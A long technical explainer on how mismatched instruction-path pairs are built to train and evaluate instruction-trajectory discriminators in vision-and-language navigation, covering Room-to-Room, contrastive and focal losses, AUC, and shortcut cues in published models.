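# Hard negatives for models that judge whether a trajectory fits an instruction, and the shortcuts they permit

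## How a discriminator is trained and how mismatched pairs are made

In vision-and-language navigation, a software agent follows directions in everyday language through a building or along a street. Most models in the field are followers, which take directions as input and output movements. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani and colleagues, 2022), a survey, lists more than two dozen benchmarks of this kind and identifies the shortage of training data as one of the field's obstacles.

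A smaller group of models only scores how well a finished trajectory fits an instruction. Papers call such a model a discriminator or a compatibility model. In navigation, the trajectory is a path, which is a sequence of viewpoints. A viewpoint is one spot in the building and the panoramic photograph taken there.

A discriminator is trained on instruction-path pairs that fit (positives) and pairs that do not (negatives). The positives come from people who wrote directions for a known path. The negatives come from a rule, such as keeping the instruction and pairing it with a different path. The choice of rule matters because it can leave a shortcut, a cue that separates positives from negatives in the data without showing that the path follows each part of the instruction at the right place and in the right order. For example, if every wrong path ends in the wrong room, a model can do well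 by comparing the last room with the last sentence, without checking whether the route turned left at the stairs. Hard negatives are meant to remove such shortcuts by changing very little in a pair that fits.

### What the score is for

Discriminators were first used to filter machine-written directions. Human-written directions are slow and expensive to collect, so several groups have trained "speakers", networks that write directions for a path. Two widely used speakers supply about 170,000 new instruction–path pairs (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*). Huang, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-modal Discriminative Model for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, read a set of machine-written directions and found that many described the start and end of the path clearly but garbled the middle. They built a discriminator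 to rank the pairs so that an agent could train on the better ones. A discriminator that checked only the start and end would still accept the directions with garbled middles.

A discriminator can also be used to choose among paths proposed by a follower. It scores each path against the instruction, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* (2020) sets this up as a multiple-choice problem with four paths, one of them successful, and *InstruGen* (2024) also lets the agent adopt the highest-scoring path as its final route. This use places different demands on the discriminator. All the candidates begin where the agent is standing, so the start of the path can't distinguish them. If success means stopping near the goal, checking the endpoint is nearly the task itself.

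Zhao and colleagues also propose using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error to increase a number, and as the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces text and the other tries to detect it. A shortcut would probably do the most harm in these uses, because training would reward the model for finding it. *NavComposer* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a matching score between instruction and trajectory for evaluation, as part of a system that grades machine-written directions without human reference text.

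### Room-to-Room

Nearly all of the early work uses Room-to-Room (R2R), a dataset that Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*. R2R is built on Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramas from 90 real buildings, mostly tidy and often luxurious homes but also offices, hotels and churches. Each building is represented as a graph whose nodes are viewpoints, on average 117 per building and 2.25 metres apart. An edge joins two viewpoints if they are at most 5 metres apart and a robot could go straight from one to the other. An agent moves by jumping from one panorama to another along these edges.

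They generated each path by sampling a start and a goal, usually in different rooms, and computing the shortest route between them through the graph. They discarded routes shorter than 5 metres and kept only those with four to six edges (five to seven viewpoints). This left 7,189 paths, averaging 10 metres. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote three instructions for each path, producing 21,567 instructions with an average length of 29 words.

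Anderson and colleagues let the workers fly through the path in a 3D viewer and asked them to "write directions so that a smart robot can find the goal location". They told the workers that the robot did not have to take the same route. The end of the path was therefore the only part the workers had to describe, and the detail they gave about the middle varied. Some described every doorway, while others wrote two short sentences. The benchmark's success measure also depends only on the end of the path, since an agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal, by whatever route.

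The training set has 14,025 instructions for paths through 61 buildings. The "validation seen" split has 1,020 instructions for other paths through the same buildings. The "validation unseen" split has 2,349 instructions from 11 buildings that don't appear in training, and the test set uses the remaining 18 buildings. The unseen split is a better test of a discriminator, because a model may have learned what the kitchens in the training buildings look like without learning much about kitchens in general.

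### Why the mismatches have to be manufactured

R2R contains only matched pairs of instructions and paths, and a discriminator cannot learn from those alone. Suppose the model turns its score into a probability $p$ that a pair matches, and training minimises the usual classification loss, which is $-\log p$ for a matched pair and $-\log(1-p)$ for a mismatched one. Without mismatched pairs, the second term never appears, and a model can reach zero loss by outputting $p = 1$ for every pair.

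Paying people to produce mismatched pairs would solve this, but a follow-up paper, *Transferable Representation Learning in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Huang, Jain and colleagues, 2019), avoids any further human annotation as a design principle. Huang and colleagues argue that rooms and routes are varied and fairly distinctive, so an instruction written for one path is very unlikely to describe another. This assumption is reasonable for paths chosen at random, but it becomes less reliable as the edits used to create mismatches get smaller.

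The ratio of negatives to positives is another choice. In their follow-up, Huang and colleagues used ten negatives for every positive. Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of positives and edited negatives, with half of the edits made to the path and half to the wording of the instruction.

One invented example illustrates all of the constructions. The path runs through four viewpoints (real R2R paths have at least five): A in a bedroom, B in the hallway outside, C beside a dining table, and D in front of a fridge. The instruction has three clauses: "Turn left out of the bedroom. Walk past the dining table. Stop by the fridge."

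### Random swaps

Path substitution keeps the instruction and pairs it with another random path from the same building. In the example, the bedroom-to-fridge directions might be paired with a path from the garage up the stairs to a study. Such a mismatch is easy to detect because almost nothing fits. The first sentence mentions a bedroom, but the first photograph shows a garage. Huang and colleagues remark that a model can score such pairs by attending only to the first or last location. The substitute is a real R2R path from the same house, so the model can't identify the mismatch from the path's shape or the style of the furniture alone. It has to compare the text with the pictures, but only a small part of them.

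Other pairs in the same training batch are cheaper still. Networks train on batches of examples, say 32 matched pairs at a time. Scoring every instruction in the batch against every path gives a 32-by-32 grid, with 32 matches on the diagonal and 992 mismatches around it that cost no effort to construct. Write $S_{ij}$ for the score of instruction $i$ with path $j$. The contrastive loss used by Zhao and colleagues asks each instruction to pick its own path out of the row:

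$$-\log \frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in score count. The same formula runs down the columns, so each path also has to pick out its own instruction.

Unless someone arranges the batches otherwise, most of those 992 mismatches join an instruction from one house to a path from another, so any object found in only one of the two houses can serve as a cue. Outside navigation, *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the same type of loss for a robot arm at a table. It matches an instruction to the change between a trajectory's first and last images, and draws negatives at random from other trajectories. If the other trajectory comes from a different table, the objects on the table may be enough to reveal the mismatch.

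The formula also shows why a model stops learning from easy negatives. In an invented example, $\tau = 0.1$, the true path scores 0.8, and three wrong paths score 0.2 each. Each wrong path's term is then $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, times the true path's, and the loss is about 0.007. The model can learn practically nothing more from that row, even if it got those scores by looking only at the last room. If one of the wrong paths instead shares its last room with the true path and scores 0.75, the loss rises to about 0.48, and the model must find some other difference between the two paths to lower it again.

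### Edits to the path

Partial reordering, from the first paper by Huang and colleagues, keeps the first and last viewpoints and shuffles the ones between. The example path A–B–C–D becomes A–C–B–D, which goes from the bedroom to the dining table, then the hallway, then the fridge. Both ends still fit the instruction, and every object it mentions still appears along the path. The mismatch is in the order, so a model can't detect it by checking only the ends or whether each landmark appears.

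There is a different way to cheat, though. The shuffle ignores the edges of the graph, so the edited path may leap from the bedroom to the dining table through a wall. In their follow-up, Huang and colleagues themselves describe the new order as "incoherent". A model could learn to flag incoherent paths and never read the instruction at all. (The shuffle also needs a safeguard. With three viewpoints in the middle, one random shuffle in six returns the original order, and the rule would then label a perfectly good pair as a misfit.)

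A random walk keeps one end of the original path and randomizes the rest. In the 2019 version, the walk is as long as the original and either starts at the same viewpoint and ends far away, or starts far away and ends at the same viewpoint. The follow-up paper defines "far" as 5 metres or more. In the example, A–B–E–F might start in the same bedroom and hallway and finish in a bathroom. Zhao and colleagues use a stricter procedure that keeps the first two or last two viewpoints, resamples the rest, changes the length by at most one step, forbids revisiting a viewpoint, and requires at least two viewpoints in common with the original.

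Either way, the path's start or end point usually changes, and a model that checks both will detect the mismatch. A model can also find a clue in the path alone, because every R2R path is a shortest route and a random walk usually is not.

Path reversal runs the whole path backwards, D–C–B–A, from fridge to bedroom. The photographs and edges stay the same, since every edge can be traveled in both directions. A reversed shortest path is still a shortest path, so its geometry doesn't reveal the mismatch. The mismatch with the instruction appears at the first viewpoint, because the text starts in a bedroom and the path starts in a kitchen. Reversal would strictly test order for a model that checks every step, but a model can also reject the path by checking only one end.

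Viewpoint swap, introduced by Zhao and colleagues, is the smallest of the path edits. It replaces one viewpoint with a neighbour of the viewpoints on either side. In the example, C might be replaced by G, a spot by a sofa that is also reachable from the hallway. The path becomes A–B–G–D, and its only error is that it never passes the dining table. To notice this from the content, a model has to link the second clause to the middle of the path, as intended. The shortcut is again geometric, because G is a neighbour of B but not necessarily of D. Viewpoints are also so close together that G may have a clear view of the dining table, in which case the "wrong" path arguably still fits.

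How hard these edits are depends on which shortcut is the concern. Huang and colleagues rank their three, from easiest to hardest, as substitution, random walk and partial reordering, because each shares more with the true path than the last. *Fine-Grained Alignment in Vision-and-Language Navigation through Bayesian Optimization* (2024) classes shuffled paths as coarse-grained negatives because they differ a lot from the original. Both descriptions seem fair. A shuffle completely defeats the endpoint check, but it also breaks the path in several places, and a model needs to spot only one break. *InstruGen* puts trajectory nodes in random order and doesn't mention fixing the ends, so the endpoints can again help a model detect these negatives.

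### Edits to the wording

All of the edits so far pair a good instruction with a bad path. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model trained only on these pairs may not learn to recognise a good path with a bad instruction, which is what a filter for machine-written directions has to catch. They therefore modelled three edits to the instruction on speakers' typical mistakes, using a language parser to find the parts to change.

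Direction swap replaces a direction word with another from the same set. The sets are left, right and around; up and down; and into and out of. The example becomes "Turn right out of the bedroom", with the rest unchanged. Every room and object is still correct and in the right order, so the model can't find the mismatch by checking landmarks. It has to detect which way the path turns but little else, since one wrong turn anywhere makes the pair a mismatch.

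Entity swap, sometimes called landmark swap, exchanges the things named in the instruction. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it by swapping a bedroom and a bathroom. Swapping the table and the fridge in the running example gives "Walk past the fridge. Stop by the dining table." A model that only checks whether the named objects appear would miss this swap, because the nouns are the same as before. A model that checks the endpoint would catch it, because the path ends at the fridge. With three landmarks, any swap of two must move the first or the last, so only instructions with at least four landmarks allow a swap that leaves both in place.

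Swapping the bedroom and the table produces a less plausible instruction, "Turn left out of the dining table." A model can reject this from the text alone, without using the photographs. The parser identifies noun phrases but doesn't distinguish places a person can walk out of from other things.

Phrase swap works on larger pieces. It removes or duplicates part of a sentence, or shuffles all the sentences except the last. Shuffling the example produces "Walk past the dining table. Turn left out of the bedroom. Stop by the fridge." This is the textual counterpart of partial reordering, with the end fixed but not the beginning. Duplication leaves visibly repeated text. Removal can produce "Turn left out of the bedroom. Stop by the fridge," which is shorter but still true, so it is debatable whether it should be labeled "mismatched."

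*Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (2021) uses a similar method, shuffling or repeating sub-instructions to make negatives, but it compares one text with another rather than text with a path. *Goal-oriented Navigation Instruction Generation with Tour Video Priors* (2026) still uses edits of this kind. It makes the wrong options in a multiple-choice test by altering directions and entities, and by deleting, adding, changing or swapping parts of the path.

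### Which cue is enough

The table's columns refer to the path for path edits and to the matching part of the text for wording edits: the first and last places it names, its length, and the objects it names and their order. The last column is an interpretation of how the pairs are constructed. It gives the least a model would need to detect the mismatch and does not describe what any trained model does.

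| Construction | Start | End | Length | Set of objects | Order | Direction words | Cheapest cue that is usually enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path substitution | changed | changed | may change | changed | changed | same | first or last room |
| Other pairs in the batch | changed | changed | may change | changed | changed | may change | almost any object, or the look of the house |
| Partial reordering | same | same | same | same | changed | same | jumps between viewpoints that are not neighbours |
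| Random walk | one end same | other end changed | same, or one step off | partly changed | partly changed | same | whichever end moved; or a detour in the path |
| Path reversal | old end | old start | same | same | reversed | same | first or last room |
| Viewpoint swap | usually same | usually same | same | one viewpoint's worth changed | otherwise same | same | one missing landmark; or a jump |
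| Direction swap | same | same | same | same | same | changed | one word against one turn |
| Entity swap | may change | may change | about the same | same | changed | same | last landmark, if it moved; or an absurd sentence |
| Phrase swap | may change | usually same | may change | same or fewer | may change | may go missing or repeat | repeated text, or first sentence against first room |

None of the constructions in the table requires a model to check every clause against every step. This is partly unavoidable, because a single error makes a pair a mismatch, so finding one is always enough. A good set of negatives can vary where the error occurs, so that no single shortcut works for all of them. The last column varies quite a lot between constructions, which is a reason to mix them rather than look for the best one.

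Other cues appear in the path alone or the text alone (jumps, detours, stutters, tables with exits). A model that relies on them is not comparing the path with the text. Adding more negatives made the same way will not fix this, because each new one contains the same cue.

### Measuring a discriminator: AUC

Both groups at Google, in 2019 and in 2021, report their results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler reading than its name. Draw one positive pair and one negative pair at random; AUC is the probability that the positive gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

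$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. This measure depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it needs no cut-off. A test with ten negatives per positive is no harder or easier on it than a balanced one, but the kind of negative makes a large difference.

Consider a hypothetical scorer that looks only at the last viewpoint and gives a 1 if it fits the last clause of the instruction and a 0 if it does not. Every positive pair gets a 1. Suppose the negatives are substituted paths, and 80% of them end somewhere visibly different. Those get a 0 and score below every positive. The other 20% end somewhere that also fits, perhaps by another fridge, so they get a 1 and tie with the positives. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

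Partially reordering a path leaves its ends unchanged, so the same scorer gives every negative a 1. Positives and negatives all tie, and the AUC is 50%, because the scorer has no information about the middle of any path.

Random walks fall between the two. If half of them keep the original end and the other half finish somewhere visibly different, the scorer gets 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%. If it also uses the first viewpoint, and the moved starts are just as easy to detect, it reaches 100% without using the middle of the trajectory.

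AUC over a mixture of negatives is the weighted average of the AUCs for each type. If half the negatives were substituted paths and half were reordered paths, the endpoint scorer would therefore score 70%, the same as a model that scored 70% on each type. The pooled AUC alone cannot distinguish the two models.

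## The 2019 discriminator that learned to look at the ends of the path

Huang and colleagues at Google presented the discriminator at a workshop in June 2019 and used it again, with a second training task, in a follow-up paper for a computer-vision conference that year. Both papers use only path edits (substitution, random walks and partial reordering). Zhao and colleagues re-tested the model in 2021.

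### From words and viewpoints to one number

The network has two halves, called towers, which work separately until the last few steps. The first tower turns each word of the instruction into a vector and passes the vectors through an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier items. This LSTM runs in both directions, so the vector for a word also reflects the words around it. The second tower does the same for the path and produces one vector per viewpoint. Its input at each viewpoint is a panorama cut into 36 views, twelve headings at each of three elevations.

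Write the word vectors as the rows of a matrix $H_X$ and the viewpoint vectors as the rows of $H_V$. The model multiplies every word vector with every viewpoint vector:

$$A = H_X H_V^{\top}$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ measures how well word $i$ matches viewpoint $j$. A 29-word instruction and a six-viewpoint path give a table with 29 rows and six columns.

The model then reduces each row to a single number, $c_i$, for how well word $i$ matches the path. This is an average over viewpoints, with softmax weights that favour the viewpoints where the match is strongest. A second average, over words, gives the final score. Its weights are a softmin, which works the other way round and favours the words with the weakest match:

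$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{A_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{A_{ik}}}\,A_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \sum_i \frac{e^{-c_i}}{\sum_k e^{-c_k}}\,c_i$$

Suppose the instruction for the earlier bedroom-to-fridge path A–B–C–D contains only the words "bedroom", "table" and "fridge", and each word has a match of 4 with its own viewpoint and 0 with the other three. Each $c_i$ is then 3.79, and so is the score. If C is replaced with a spot from which no table is visible, the row for "table" is all zeros and its $c_i$ drops to 0. A plain average of the three words would still be 2.53, but the softmin puts 96% of the weight on "table", so the score falls to 0.16. One badly matched word can therefore give the whole pair a low score, which is necessary for a step-by-step check.

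In this example, shuffling the path to A–C–B–D rearranges the table's columns but leaves the same numbers in each row, so the score stays at 3.79. The formula uses each word's best viewpoint, wherever it falls on the path, and has no term for order. Order can therefore affect the score only through the vectors. The LSTM can, for example, give a dining table seen after a hallway a different vector from one seen after a bedroom.

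The softmin doesn't force the model to check every word, either. If the network learns to give the middle words a high match with any viewpoint, those words never have the lowest match, and the first and last words decide the score. The network has to learn something similar anyway for "the", "and" and full stops, which have their own rows but don't correspond to anything in a photograph. The architecture allows the model to check the middle of the path, but whether it does so depends on the negatives.

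### 83% on one test, 64.5% on another

Huang and colleagues first trained the discriminator on substituted paths alone. It reached an AUC of 83% on new substituted paths but 64.5% on a test of reordered paths and random walks.

They attribute the drop to the endpoint shortcut, which works on substituted paths, while the other two kinds of negatives may require a model to align the whole instruction with the whole path. They then removed substituted paths from the test to keep it challenging, so every later AUC in both papers is measured only on the two harder kinds.

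The numbers are consistent with a model that checks only the ends of a path, which would score 50% on reordered paths. If the test has equal numbers of reordered paths and random walks (the follow-up uses three of each per positive), an overall score of 64.5% would mean 79% on the random walks. It is plausible that this is slightly below the 83% on substitutes, because a random walk usually has one wrong end, while a substitute has two.

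The results fit another shortcut about as well. A model could ignore order and position and only check whether the rooms along the path match the rooms in the text. It would also do well on substitutes, score 50% on reordered paths and fall somewhere in between on random walks. Huang and colleagues report only the pooled figure for the hard test, and they did not run the direct check of hiding the middle viewpoints to see whether the score stayed at 83%. The drop to 64.5% is good evidence that the model had not learned step-by-step correspondence, but weaker evidence about which cue it used instead.

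### The alignment plots

The evidence for the ends in particular comes from plots of the table $A$ for a single pair. The score is computed through $A$, so plotting it shows which words match which viewpoints. Huang and colleagues plotted it for two models on the same pair, a path of six viewpoints whose instruction leads out of a door, down a hallway and into a bedroom. For the model trained on substitution alone, they saw no clear pattern, "except maybe towards the end of sequences". For the model trained on all three kinds, the dark cells form a rough diagonal, with early words matching early viewpoints and late words matching late ones. The phrase "exit the door" lines up with images that contain the door, and "enter the bedroom" also lines up correctly.

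Huang and colleagues chose this one example and give no count over the whole validation set. The diagonal could also come from position alone. An LSTM's vectors can carry information about how far along the sequence they are, so a model that matched early with early and late with late would produce a diagonal without recognising any objects. The two phrases they single out don't rule this out, because one comes near the start of the instruction and the other near the end, roughly where position alone would put them. Drawing the table for the same instruction with a wrong path would help. If the diagonal stayed, it would have little to do with what is in the photographs.

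The missing pattern in the first plot is also hard to interpret. The vector for the last viewpoint includes a summary of everything before it, so a dark cell in the last column doesn't prove that the model used only the last room. The plots illustrate the explanation adequately and differ in the direction the AUCs suggest, but they are a weak test of it.

### Mixing easy and hard negatives

The obvious remedy is to train on the hard negatives. On its own, this did surprisingly little.

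| Negatives used in training | AUC on reordered paths and random walks |
|---|---|
| Substitution only | 64.5% |
| One hard kind only | 60.5% and 63.1% |
| Both hard kinds | 66.0% |
| Substitution and one hard kind | 70.8% and 72.1% |
| All three, mixed together | 72.0% |
| Substitution first, then both hard kinds | 76.2% |

(The place of the 66.0% is an inference from the text, where Huang and colleagues write that substitution helps across the board and that the two hard kinds alone fail to reach similar performance.)

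Training on substitution alone beat training on either hard kind alone, although the test contains no substituted paths. This is probably partly because the test also includes the other hard kind, which a model trained on only one hasn't seen. That can't explain the third row, where the training negatives are of exactly the kinds in the test but the gain over substitution alone is only 1.5 points.

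Huang and colleagues suggest that easy negatives help the model start learning. A path that begins in a bathroom does not fit "Exit the bedroom", and from many such pairs the model can learn what the things named in the instructions look like in photographs. How the hard negatives are built supports this. A reordered path contains the same rooms as the original, so it gives almost no help to a model that has yet to learn what a bedroom looks like. The model can use the order of the rooms only once it can recognise them. Random walks help somewhat more, but they keep part of the correct path.

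They tested the idea with a curriculum, training on easy examples before hard ones. The model trained first on substituted paths alone, then on reordered paths and random walks. This gave 76.2%, the best figure in the workshop paper and 4.2 points higher than training on all three kinds mixed together.

Some of those 4.2 points may come from matching the test. The last stage of the curriculum uses only the kinds of negatives that appear in the test, whereas four in ten negatives in the follow-up's mixture are substitutes. Matching the test isn't enough by itself, or the row with both hard kinds would have done better, but it may have helped after a good start. Huang and colleagues also don't report how the final model scored on substituted paths, so it could have become worse at the easy kind. They give one figure per mixture, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference like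 72.0% against 72.1% is meaningless.

Whether the model saw the houses in training matters more than most of these differences. In the follow-up, Huang and colleagues report results on both validation splits for the model trained on the mixture. It reaches 82.6% in houses it saw in training and 72.0% in new ones, and this 10.6-point gap is over twice the gain from the curriculum. The table lists the 72.0% figure, which suggests that all its results are for new houses.

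### Predicting the next scene

The follow-up leaves the curriculum out and adds a second task. At each step along a path, the model has to pick out the scene that comes next, or the one after that, from a set of candidates $F$ in which only one is right and the others come from negative paths. Let $h_t$ be the path tower's summary after $t$ viewpoints and $v_{t+k}$ the image vector of the scene $k$ steps ahead, with $k$ equal to 1 or 2. The loss has the same shape as the contrastive loss in the previous section:

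$$-\log \frac{f(v_{t+k}, h_t)}{\sum_{v_j \in F} f(v_j, h_t)} \qquad\qquad f(v, h_t) = e^{\,v^{\top} W_k h_t}$$

Here $W_k$ is a learned matrix. In this version the path tower runs only forwards, because otherwise $h_t$ would already contain the answer.

Huang and colleagues describe the prediction as conditioned on the instruction, but their formula has no term for the instruction, and the summary $h_t$ depends only on the images so far. They later note that the task has "no cross-modal components" to train the language tower. The model learns from this task which views tend to follow which in a house.

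They trained one model on matching alone, one on next scenes alone, and one on both with equal weight, and tested all three on the two hard kinds of negative:

| Training task | Houses seen in training | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 82.6% | 72.0% |
| Next scene | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Both | 84.0% | 79.2% |

The second task adds 7.2 points in new houses, more than the curriculum did. Huang and colleagues interpret this as an improvement at matching instructions to paths. Some of the gain may instead come from detecting the jumps in reordered paths without using the instruction, since learning which views follow which would help a model detect them.

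The 62.1% supports this. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they got a match score from a model trained only on next scenes. They may have used the usual score with a language tower that had never learned to connect words with images, or they may have measured how predictable each path was. Either way, nothing in its training could teach the model whether an instruction fits a path, so nearly all of the 12 points above chance must come from the path alone. The figure also barely changes between familiar and new houses, as expected of a cue that doesn't depend on knowing the rooms.

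A model that detected jumps perfectly and ignored the instruction would score 100% on reordered paths, because every path whose order the shuffle changes contains a jump. Room-to-Room paths are shortest routes. If an edge joined two viewpoints that were not consecutive on the path, the shortest route would have taken that edge and skipped the viewpoints between them. So only consecutive viewpoints are neighbours, and any other order includes at least one jump. Random walks follow the graph and contain no jumps, so the model would score 50% on them and 75% on equal numbers of both. That is above the 72.0% for the mixture and just below the 76.2% for the curriculum.

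Real models receive photographs rather than coordinates, so they will miss many jumps. If the next-scene model was at chance on random walks, its 62.1% implies about 74% on reordered paths. It may also have learned something from the detours in random walks. *Take the Scenic Route* (2020) attributes biases in how navigation agents choose moves to Room-to-Room's sampling of shortest paths, so models can evidently learn the shortest-path pattern that a detour breaks.

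There is evidence on the other side too. Huang and colleagues used the trained towers as the starting point for followers, which have no mismatched paths to reject, so spotting jumps does not in itself help them. One follower, trained by reinforcement learning, reached the goal in new houses 41.1% of the time without this start, 44.8% after the matching task and 46.1% after both tasks. After the next-scene task alone, it dropped to 33.7%. The second task therefore seems to improve the image vectors a little when a model learns it together with matching. If the cue is so general, it is also odd that the second task adds only 1.4 points in familiar houses. Perhaps the matching model already knows which rooms adjoin in those houses, but that is a guess.

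The most likely explanation for the 7.2 points is a mix of better vision and jump detection, though this is an inference, not a finding of the paper. Separate AUCs for reordered paths and random walks would show roughly how much each contributes, since jump detection can only help with reordered paths. A blind baseline, a model that gets the path without the instruction, would also show this.

### Sorting machine-written directions

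The errors in machine-written directions are real ones. Huang and colleagues used the model from the curriculum to score the large set of directions that Fried and colleagues' speaker generated in 2018. The mean score was 0.501, against 0.679 for human-written directions in the validation split with familiar houses. Both sets come from houses that the model knew, so the difference should reflect the directions or the paths. If the errors in the machine-written directions are mostly in the middle, the lower score suggests that the model was somewhat sensitive to the middle. The machine-written text is also far more repetitive, with 369 distinct words against 2,602 in the human training set, and that could have lowered the score.

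Human-written directions in new houses had a mean score of 0.382, lower than machine-written directions in familiar houses. One set of human directions, which leads up some steps to a pair of beige couches, scored 0.00004. AUC doesn't reveal these low scores because it compares positives and negatives within the same split. A fixed cut-off across all houses would reject good directions from new houses.

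The ranking does separate better data from worse. Huang and colleagues tested this by training followers only on small slices of the machine-written data. A follower trained on the top 1% reached the goal in new houses 20.4% of the time, compared with 15.4% for one trained on the bottom 1%. For 2% slices, the figures were 22.3% and 17.5%.

A random sample of the same size did better than the highest-scoring pairs, though, with 22.1% when using 1% of the pairs and 24.3% when using 2%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since the highest-scoring pairs may resemble one another. Sampling at random from the top 40% gave the best results, 22.6% and 25.6%, only 0.5 and 1.3 points more than sampling from the full set, which needs no discriminator. On a measure that also penalises detours, the sample from the top 40% was worse than the one from the full set at 1% and better at 2%. The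 follow-up paper repeats the comparison of top and bottom pairs and concludes that the model scores pairs effectively, but it omits the random samples.

In a last experiment, they added machine-written pairs to the human-written training set. The success rate in new houses was 32.1% with no machine-written pairs, 35.2% with the top 1%, and 36.0% with all of them. They present this as a sign that a small, well-chosen fraction is enough, but they did not try adding a random 1%, which might have worked just as well given how well random samples did on their own.

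## The 2021 model trained on six kinds of edit

Huang and colleagues edited only the path and had no labelled set of good and bad real instructions to test on. Zhao and colleagues added three wording edits, changed the network and the loss, and tested their model on real instructions as well as edited pairs. The model is much better at catching edits than at telling good real instructions from bad ones, and some changes that improved one ability made the other worse.

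### Two encoders and one score

The model is a dual encoder. One network turns the instruction into a single vector, another does the same for the path, and the model combines the two vectors only to compute the final score. The instruction network is a bidirectional LSTM. In the best version, its inputs come from BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

The path network is a two-layer LSTM that goes through the viewpoints in order. At each one it receives a weighted average of the 36 views, along with the views towards the previous and next viewpoints. Every view comes with its heading and elevation, so the network has direct information about which way the path turns. The 2019 model had neither the views along the route nor any encoding of position.

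The score is the cosine of the angle between the instruction vector $h^w$ and the path vector $h^v$:

$$S = \frac{h^w \cdot h^v}{\lVert h^w\rVert\,\lVert h^v\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The 2019 model compared every word with every viewpoint before any averaging. The 2021 model first compresses the instruction and the path into one vector each, so it never compares the words "dining table" directly with the photograph of the dining table. A mismatch between them can affect the score only if both encoders have kept that detail in their vectors. In return, scoring takes little compute. A batch of 32 instructions and 32 paths needs 64 encodings, and each of the 1,024 scores is then a simple product of two vectors.

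The extra inputs may also allow a shortcut. If an edit replaces a viewpoint with one behind a wall, the view towards it shows the wall. A network could learn to flag such edits without using the instruction.

### The training pairs and the loss

Zhao and colleagues built their matched pairs from about 14,000 human-written training instructions, because a model trained on the output of the speakers they meant to evaluate might have overfitted to those speakers. They paraphrased each instruction by translating it into another language and back, using ten languages. They kept a paraphrase only if its wording overlapped moderately with the original, which removed bad translations and near-copies. This gave 110,601 matched pairs, but still only 4,675 different paths.

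During training, they sampled true pairs, wording edits and path edits in a 2:1:1 ratio, with equal shares for the three kinds of wording edit and for the three kinds of path edit. A batch of 48 pairs therefore has about 24 true pairs and about four examples of each of the six kinds of edit.

The loss has two terms. Let $M_i$ be 1 if pair $i$ is true and 0 if it contains an edit, and let $N$ be the number of pairs in the batch:

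$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_{i:\,M_i=1}\left(\ell^{\text{row}}_i + \ell^{\text{col}}_i\right) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-q_i)^{\gamma}\,(-\log q_i)$$

The first term is the contrastive loss described earlier, with $\ell^{\text{row}}_i$ for the rows of the score grid and $\ell^{\text{col}}_i$ for its columns. The model also learns the temperature $\tau$. An edited pair has no row or column loss of its own because it has no right answer, but its text and path still appear among the wrong answers for the other pairs. These wrong answers are easy to reject because they usually involve a different path. The batching, as described, does not ensure that an instruction and its edited copy appear in the same batch.

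The second term does that job by classifying each pair on its own as a match or a mismatch. The model turns the score into a probability of a match, $p_i = \sigma(aS_{ii} + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Without $a$ and $b$, the highest possible cosine would give a probability of only 73%. The probability the model gives the correct label is $q_i$, which is $p_i$ for a true pair and $1-p_i$ for an edited one. The weight $\beta$, set to 1, balances the two terms.

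With $\gamma = 0$, the second term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Zhao and colleagues set $\gamma = 2$, which makes it a focal loss, a formula from *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) that shrinks the contribution of examples the model already gets right. A pair with $q = 0.9$ has a loss of 0.105 under cross-entropy and 0.00105 under focal loss. A pair with $q = 0.3$ has losses of 1.20 and 0.59. The harder pair thus counts about 11 times as much as the easier one under cross-entropy and 560 times as much under focal loss.

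### Training edits against test edits

The table below gives AUCs in percent for ten models that differ only in the edits used in training. All ten use BERT, paraphrases and both loss terms. The six edit columns cover new paths through houses that the models saw in training. The last two columns cover real instructions. Human-written R2R directions count as good without being tested, and machine-written ones count as good if two out of three people who followed them reached the goal.

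| Edits in training | Direction swap | Entity swap | Phrase swap | Viewpoint swap | Random walk | Path reversal | Real, familiar houses | Real, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Direction swap | 89.0 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 68.9 | 70.1 |
| Entity swap | 70.3 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 84.4 | 90.9 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
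| Phrase swap | 70.1 | 72.5 | 85.5 | 65.5 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| Viewpoint swap | 70.7 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 91.9 | 72.1 | 70.7 |
| Random walk | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 81.7 | 95.1 | 91.6 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Path reversal | 71.0 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 65.3 | 86.3 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 69.4 |
| All three wording edits | 85.1 | 88.6 | 82.5 | 64.9 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| All three path edits | 71.7 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 92.2 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
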